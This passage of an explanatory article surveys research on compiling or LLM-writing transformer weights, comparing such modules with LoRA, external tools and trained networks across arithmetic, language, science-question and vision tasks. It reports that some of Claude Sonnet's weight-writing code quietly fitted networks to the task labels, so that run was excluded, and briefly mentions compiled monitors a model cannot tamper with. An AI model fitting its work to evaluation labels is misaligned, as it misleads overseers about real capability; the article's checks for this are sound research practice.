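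The agent also wrote modules for multiplication. It could test the host only on numbers of up to six digits, yet the modules were right on every test problem with 13 to 20 digits. LoRA, given the same number of examples, solved at most 0.5 per cent of those problems. On the BIG-Bench tasks, LoRA often did as well as the modules, but it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, and its score on the truth-telling task fell from 99.9 to 55.8 per cent when the wording changed.

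With five modules installed, Qwen's overall score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35.01 of a Qwen model with seven billion weights. The whole gain came from the six parts of the test that the modules cover (swaps with three, five and seven objects count as separate parts). Scores on the other 18 parts, and on five other benchmarks, did not change.

Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the tests and the success criteria in advance, so these results are stronger than most in this area. The modules are still brittle. They respond to a fixed prompt format, and new wordings lowered the worst of them to 76.8 per cent. The addition modules from an earlier stage can fail if a carry has to pass through a long run of columns. Three of Qwen's five multiplication modules solved a problem on a server but did nothing when given the same problem on a laptop's graphics chip, which rounds differently.

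The modules do not always work together either. All five worked together in Qwen, but in Gemma every multiplication module interfered with the one for swapped objects, changing the answers of one or the other, so Rivadeneira Quintero left multiplication out. An earlier module's gate opened at every line break, which stopped a neighbouring module from working.

### Compared with calling a program

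An ordinary program does all of these jobs at least as well. When Sah used a few lines of Python to find and calculate the sums, Granite answered all 1,200 problems correctly with no added weights. Rivadeneira Quintero cites Turnstyle, which scored 100 per cent on swapped objects and truth-telling using a parser and a solver outside the weights. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model could run on the same machine as LM², might need fewer resources and would be easier to update.

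A model with a built-in circuit may still need an outside program. In LM², a separate program prompts the host model to judge whether a message requests a story, then uses the host's scores for "yes" and "no" to determine whether to open the tool call. This router was correct on 56 of 60 messages. The four errors were requests for a haiku, a limerick and the history of the Eiffel Tower, and a question about a story the user had read. An external storyteller with the same router would have made the same mistakes.

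Besides working where outside code is not allowed, embedding produces a single file, which is easier to distribute than a model with a set of tools. Agrawal argues that compiled weights could also hold monitoring tools that the model cannot tamper with. Saldyt and Kambhampati favor embedding mainly because gradients can pass through a built-in program, though they don't propose to replace ordinary tools entirely.

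Exact arithmetic may also help a language model less than it seems. Sah's grafts raised scores on school maths problems by only about one point. Rivadeneira Quintero gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a perfect external calculator for sums and differences on GSM-HARD, a version of such problems with large numbers. The score rose from 23.5 to 28.25 per cent, and to 32 per cent with all four operations. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model set up the wrong calculation, which a better calculator can't fix.

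### Side by side, with text in between

In most of these systems the written and trained parts do not compute together. LM² switches its host off while it writes. In Sah's grafts the two parts have separate entries in the stream and interact only through normalisation and tokens. The host writes "347 + 586 =", the circuit writes 933, and the host reads 933 like any other text. A model exchanges text with an external calculator in the same way, and this exchange caused Granite's trouble with single digits. These systems pass the combination test only in the weak sense that the circuit works and the host keeps its abilities.

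Rivadeneira Quintero's modules come closer. They sit in the host's layers and use its embeddings to tell which digit or name is at a position. The agent found those signals without gradient descent, by averaging the host's activity over many tokens. But a digit or a name is a property of a single token, and none of the written modules takes its input from something the host has computed, such as the two quantities to be added in a word problem.

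When a trained model has learned to use an exact part more fully, the connection to that part was trained. Dugan and colleagues had to train a transformer around their fact store, and *Compiling to transformers* does the same with its attention head. Rivadeneira Quintero also cites Granitzer and colleagues (2026), who put a frozen memory module into Gemma 3 1B and trained the parts that write to it, read from it and decide when to use it. Their model solved all 750 public problems about swapped objects. The designers could specify the memory exactly, but they relied on training to connect it to the way Gemma represents a swap.

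## Tasks for which nobody can state the algorithm

Granitzer and colleagues lacked only a description of how Gemma represents a swap. For tasks such as translating a text or recognising a face, nobody can state the procedure, so even a better compiler would have no program to compile.

Weiss and colleagues accepted this limit when they introduced RASP, restricting themselves to "tasks for which a human can encode a solution". They did not expect a strong language model in RASP because, they reasoned, no programming language could express one. Taken literally, that claim goes too far, since a trained language model is already a program, made of a few hundred lines of code and a very long list of numbers. But nobody can write an equally good program from what they know about language, without extracting the numbers from text.

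At least one programmer has tried this on a very small scale, and reports in the blog post *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* setting transformer weights by hand to translate English into French on about 150 sentences, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones on a couple of hundred, and to judge sentiment. The programmer calls these versions very crude. With so few sentences, it is also possible to adjust the weights for each sentence that fails, and those adjustments may not help with new sentences.

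In November 2026, three projects got much further by having language models do the writing. They differ in how much of each network's content the language model specified, how much a program derived by counting in text, and how much came from gradient descent.

### Keyword rules for sentences

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, asked Claude models to write transformers for 17 tasks without using backpropagation. Claude writes code that sets every weight, checks the network's score on a visible set of examples, and revises the code. The final score comes from a hidden set of examples. Thirteen of the tasks have a known algorithm, such as multiplying five-digit numbers. In all 26 of its runs on these tasks, Claude Opus produced a network that got every hidden example right.

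The other four tasks use ordinary English. The network must judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether one sentence follows from another, or what kind of answer a question needs (a person, place, number, description, abbreviation or something else). Opus's question classifier got 87.3 per cent of the hidden questions right.

1. The network reads the question as up to 80 characters. Twenty heads each copy one nearby earlier character to every position, so that a neuron there can detect a whole word.
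2. About 400 neurons act as AND gates, each for one word, word stem or opening word. Every pattern has a class, such as "person", and a priority.
3. At the end of the question, a head attends to the match with the highest value of 300 × priority − 3 × position, and copies its class.
4. If no pattern matches, the network answers "some other thing".

Positions go up to about 80, so the position term never exceeds about 240 and the match with the higher priority always wins. Between two matches of equal priority, the earlier one wins. A question that opens with "who" counts as asking for a person even if it later mentions a city, because an opening "who" has a higher priority than nouns for places. The network misclassifies a question when it contains no listed keyword or when the wrong noun wins.

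Mehta and colleagues did not train a network on the same questions for comparison. On questions from the same collection, Friedman and colleagues' small ordinary transformer scored 88.6 per cent and their learned program 85.6. With only 500 hidden questions, the written network's score of 87.3 could be about three points off in either direction, so it did roughly as well as small trained ones. But questions suit keyword rules unusually well, because the opening word often determines the answer. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks trail deeper trained models on harder language tasks.

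Results on news articles are similar. According to Ok and Lee, networks that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote without seeing any articles sorted them by topic with about 84 per cent accuracy. Training from random weights needed thousands of labelled articles to match that, so Claude's general knowledge took the place of a lot of data. But the simple baseline that Friedman and colleagues used for news topics, trained on plenty of labels, reached 89.6 per cent.

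A longer list of rules can improve a network's score. Mehta and colleagues had a Claude session describe each network in at most 200 words, then asked fresh sessions to rebuild the network from that description. Control sessions wrote a network for the same task without the description. For the question task, a control session could produce rule lists with 207 million parameters, and such lists can score higher than the compact network.

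The 200-word description of the compact question classifier gives the order of priorities and mentions that nouns for places count toward "place", but it does not list the 400 patterns. A language model that rebuilds the network from it has to supply the patterns using knowledge of English learned by gradient descent on text.

Code that writes weights can also derive them from the task's examples. For instance, it might count how often each word occurs with each label in the labelled questions and set the weights from the counts. The counting then takes the place of training, and nobody has stated a rule. Mehta and colleagues looked for this by altering the task data and rerunning the weight-writing code. They could check all but 31 of Opus's 1,334 versions, and none of the versions they checked depended on the labels. Of Claude Sonnet's 1,341 versions, 50 depended on the labels and 215 could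 not be checked. Mehta and colleagues excluded the Sonnet run that had fitted its networks to the labels from their comparison of language tasks. Even Opus got some information from the examples, because it saw a score for each of about 40 versions per run.

### Writing down school science

Ok and Lee tested whether a language model could write down enough knowledge to pass a science test. The test has 3,530 four-option school questions from a collection called ARC. Each language model was given ten example questions with answers and could try out what it built on questions it made up. When allowed to choose the design, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all built a table of facts with a fixed lookup procedure instead of a Transformer.

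Opus's first table holds 4,288 facts. A word list maps related forms such as "bird" and "birds" to one concept. For each option, the procedure multiplies how well each fact matches the question by how well it matches the words that only that option contains. The option's score comes mostly from the fact with the highest product. One test question asks which adaptation helps a bird fly. The fact "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" shares two concepts with the question and two with the option "hollow bones", so the product would be 4 if every concept counted equally. Opus gave rarer concepts more weight, and "hollow bones" scored 70, while the three wrong options scored 13 to 22.

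Each writer then improved its model over several generations. A new session received the better of the previous two models and that model's score on separate validation questions, but not which questions the model got wrong. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small network trained from scratch | 35.8 | 26.4 | 32.7 |
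| Transformer written by Opus 5.5 | 40.0 | 28.2 | 36.1 |
| Last fact table by GPT-6 Astra | 52.3 | 33.9 | 46.2 |
| Last fact table by GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.1 | 33.7 | 47.4 |
| First fact table by Opus 5.5 | 59.0 | 34.2 | 50.8 |
| Last fact table by Opus 5.5 | 62.6 | 37.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained, then trained on ARC | 87.0 | 72.1 | 82.1 |

Guessing scores 25. The networks trained from scratch are weak baselines, because they had only 3,358 questions to learn from, and those questions contain little of the science needed to answer them. Pretrained models are a fairer comparison. The best tables beat Gemma 3 270M, which scored 39.2 after training on ARC, but were behind the smaller UltraBERT-150M, which scored 63.8, and far behind Qwen3.5-0.8B.

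Ok and Lee ran several controls to find out where the tables' accuracy came from. A keyword search over the text of Opus's last tables scored 48.4, and the tables themselves scored 54.1 (both averages of two runs), so most of the accuracy comes from the sentences and about six points from the scoring procedure. Opus does not seem to have copied the test. About 2 per cent of test questions overlapped with a line it had written, the same rate as for ARC training questions it had not seen during the work, and deleting the overlapping lines lowered the score by 0.1 points. Forbidding Opus to write practice questions lowered it by about one point.

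The tables are also easy to inspect. Removing one line changed about one answer in 3,530, and keeping only the best fact for each option lowered accuracy by less than two points. A person can therefore trace most answers to a sentence and correct that sentence.

These tables cover only what their writers stated. Opus's last table, unchanged, scored 50.1 on another set of school science questions, but its tables scored close to chance on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects. Adding lines brought diminishing returns, as Opus's tables gained 2.6 points over the first two rounds of revision and 1.0 over the next two.

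For 45 per cent of the hard questions, the table had a fact linking the question to the right answer, but a fact supporting a wrong answer scored higher. That figure overstates how often the table held the answer, because a fact counted as a link if it shared one concept with the question and one with the answer. Still, Ok and Lee conclude that both the word matching and the facts in the table limit accuracy. Nobody has written a procedure that reliably decides which fact is relevant to a question, and adding facts to the tables does not provide one.

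Ok and Lee also asked for a model that simply continues text, without naming a test. Each writer guessed the test and designed for that guess, and the results were worse.

### Photographs

Networks are harder to write for images than for sentences, because the input has no words. Ok and Lee had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks that sort small photographs into ten kinds of object, such as cars and birds. Working from raw pixels, these networks scored 21 to 28 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Ok and Lee say this is because a weight on one pixel has no meaning that a writer can name. Astra's network for handwritten digits had failed in much the same way.

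Accuracy rose to 96.1 per cent when a trained network, DINOv2, first turned each photograph into tokens. Opus looked at five pictures for each token, named the objects in them, and filled a table with the results. Gradient descent on the same tokens did about as well with 100 labelled photographs, so the recognition happened in DINOv2 and Opus only had to label the tokens.

Mehta and colleagues studied vision by predicting the brain activity of people looking at photographs. Their agent wrote an 865-line program with no trained weights that computes 9,996 quantities from each picture, including edges at eight orientations, contour curvature, texture boundaries and shading. A fitted linear formula then uses these quantities to predict activity at each point in the brain. The program did as well as a trained network in the early visual cortex, which responds to features such as edges. It did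 worse than the network in the ventral visual cortex, which has areas that respond to faces and places.

The program does well on tasks where neuroscientists can already describe the computation, just as Olah could write curve detectors once he understood the trained ones. Mehta and colleagues note that the agent's designs chain only one or two stages of computation before the linear formula, and that nobody yet knows how to program deep hierarchies without backpropagation.

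### Counting instead of stating

Someone who cannot state the patterns of a language can still write a program that counts them. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code*, Kim (2026) used Gemini 4 Neon to design a compiler that turns text into tables. Some tables list which token tends to follow a given run of one to five tokens. If "the capital of France is" occurred 1,000 times in the text and "Paris" came next 600 times, the row for that phrase would give "Paris" a high score. Other tables allow gaps between the tokens, group synonyms or hold explicit rules for phrases. There are 18 sources of predictions in all, and four of them use the current document instead of stored counts.

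The compiler processed 31.8 billion tokens without any gradient steps. Its tables take up 7.96 GiB, more than 97 per cent of the model's stored bytes. Kim then froze the tables and trained a transformer of 103 million weights on 10 billion other tokens. The transformer makes its own predictions and learns how much to rely on each table at each position.

On unseen documents, the combined model's perplexity per word is 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a trained network of the same size without tables. This lowers the bits needed per word by 3 per cent, from 5.70 to 5.54. Kim estimates that making the trained network about one and a half times as large would have the same effect. That would add some 50 million weights, or 0.1 GB at two bytes each, whereas the tables of counts take up 8.5 GB. The tables also had an advantage in this comparison, because the network without them was not trained on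 the 31.8 billion tokens used for the counts. However, Kim found that perplexity fell with every doubling of the tables, with no sign of levelling off.

A language model therefore wrote the code for 97 per cent of the bytes, but most of the numbers came from data, and a trained network does most of the predicting. Gemini's contribution was choosing what to count. A person can read a row of counts, which is an advantage over trained weights.

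Kim also tried to add new facts after training. Writing them into the tables failed because the last few tokens before an answer are usually part of the question's standard wording, which many facts share. Kim instead stored each fact as a record containing its subject, its answer and the trained network's internal state at the point where the answer is due. A record took effect only if the subject appeared in the last 64 tokens and the network's current state closely matched the stored one. After 10,000 facts were added, the model correctly answered 99.9 per cent of the questions and 97.4 per cent of their paraphrases, and its perplexity hardly changed.

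These records store facts as explicitly as Ok and Lee's tables do, but they handle new wordings much better because the trained network recognises when two differently worded questions ask for the same thing.

### Whether the missing programs exist

These results fit an old argument that intelligence is hard to specify. People can tell whether one sentence follows from another without being able to say how. The rules they can state cover the common cases, and each further rule covers fewer. The writers in these projects got about as far as keywords, single facts and edges. If understanding consists largely of millions of small regularities, as AI Frontiers suggests in its account of trained models as complex systems, then a full specification would be about as long as the trained weights, too long for anyone to write or read.

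Mehta and colleagues' rebuilding test offers some evidence about length. Descriptions of at most 200 words were enough to rebuild all 13 networks with known algorithms perfectly, but control sessions with no description also solved all 13 tasks, so this shows mainly that the writer already knew the algorithms. Sessions that rebuilt the visual cortex program from a 185-word description recovered only 37 per cent of its advantage over a standard model of edge detection. But a program that needs more than 185 words may still be short enough for a person to understand.

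Language models might supply programs that people cannot, because they write much faster and draw on more text than anyone could read. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent designed two of its circuits itself. One of its modules for the directions task turns each clause into a move or a turn, keeps track of the heading, and answers "yes" if all the moves cancel out. But any programmer could have stated that procedure, or one for any other task in that study. Mehta and colleagues found that their agents combined known methods rather than inventing new computational principles.

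Language models, like people, seem to have trouble explaining how they do things. Claude Opus 5.5 could presumably answer nearly all the ARC questions itself, yet its best table answers 54 per cent. It probably has little more access to the trained weights it uses to read a question than a person has to the workings of their visual cortex. Better writers may narrow this gap, as they did within months on Breakout. They could also write far longer programs, like the rule lists with 207 million parameters. A person could read any one rule, but nobody would have checked how the rules interact. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone would have designed the network in the sense that engineers design a bridge.

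The missing programs could also come from trained networks. Programmers did not think of adding with cosines until researchers found trained networks doing it, so researchers may find algorithms for other tasks that lack one today by looking inside networks that do them. So far the evidence comes from small cases, such as the short programs that Huang and colleagues recovered from small transformers on small tasks. The description of the curve detectors, one of the best there is, left out some of the curve features, and nobody has extracted a program for reading a sentence.

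Even an incomplete written model can help in the search, because people can see what it relies on. Mehta and colleagues' agent also wrote features to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. Its score rose slowly to 0.067 and then jumped to 0.104, well above the 0.079 for features from GPT-2 XL, a trained language model. The new features encoded only each word's position in the story, which helped because the scanner's signal starts high and ends low whatever the person hears. A trained network could use the same pattern without anyone noticing. After Mehta and colleagues cut off the ends of the recordings, features based on meaning did about as well as those from GPT-2 XL.
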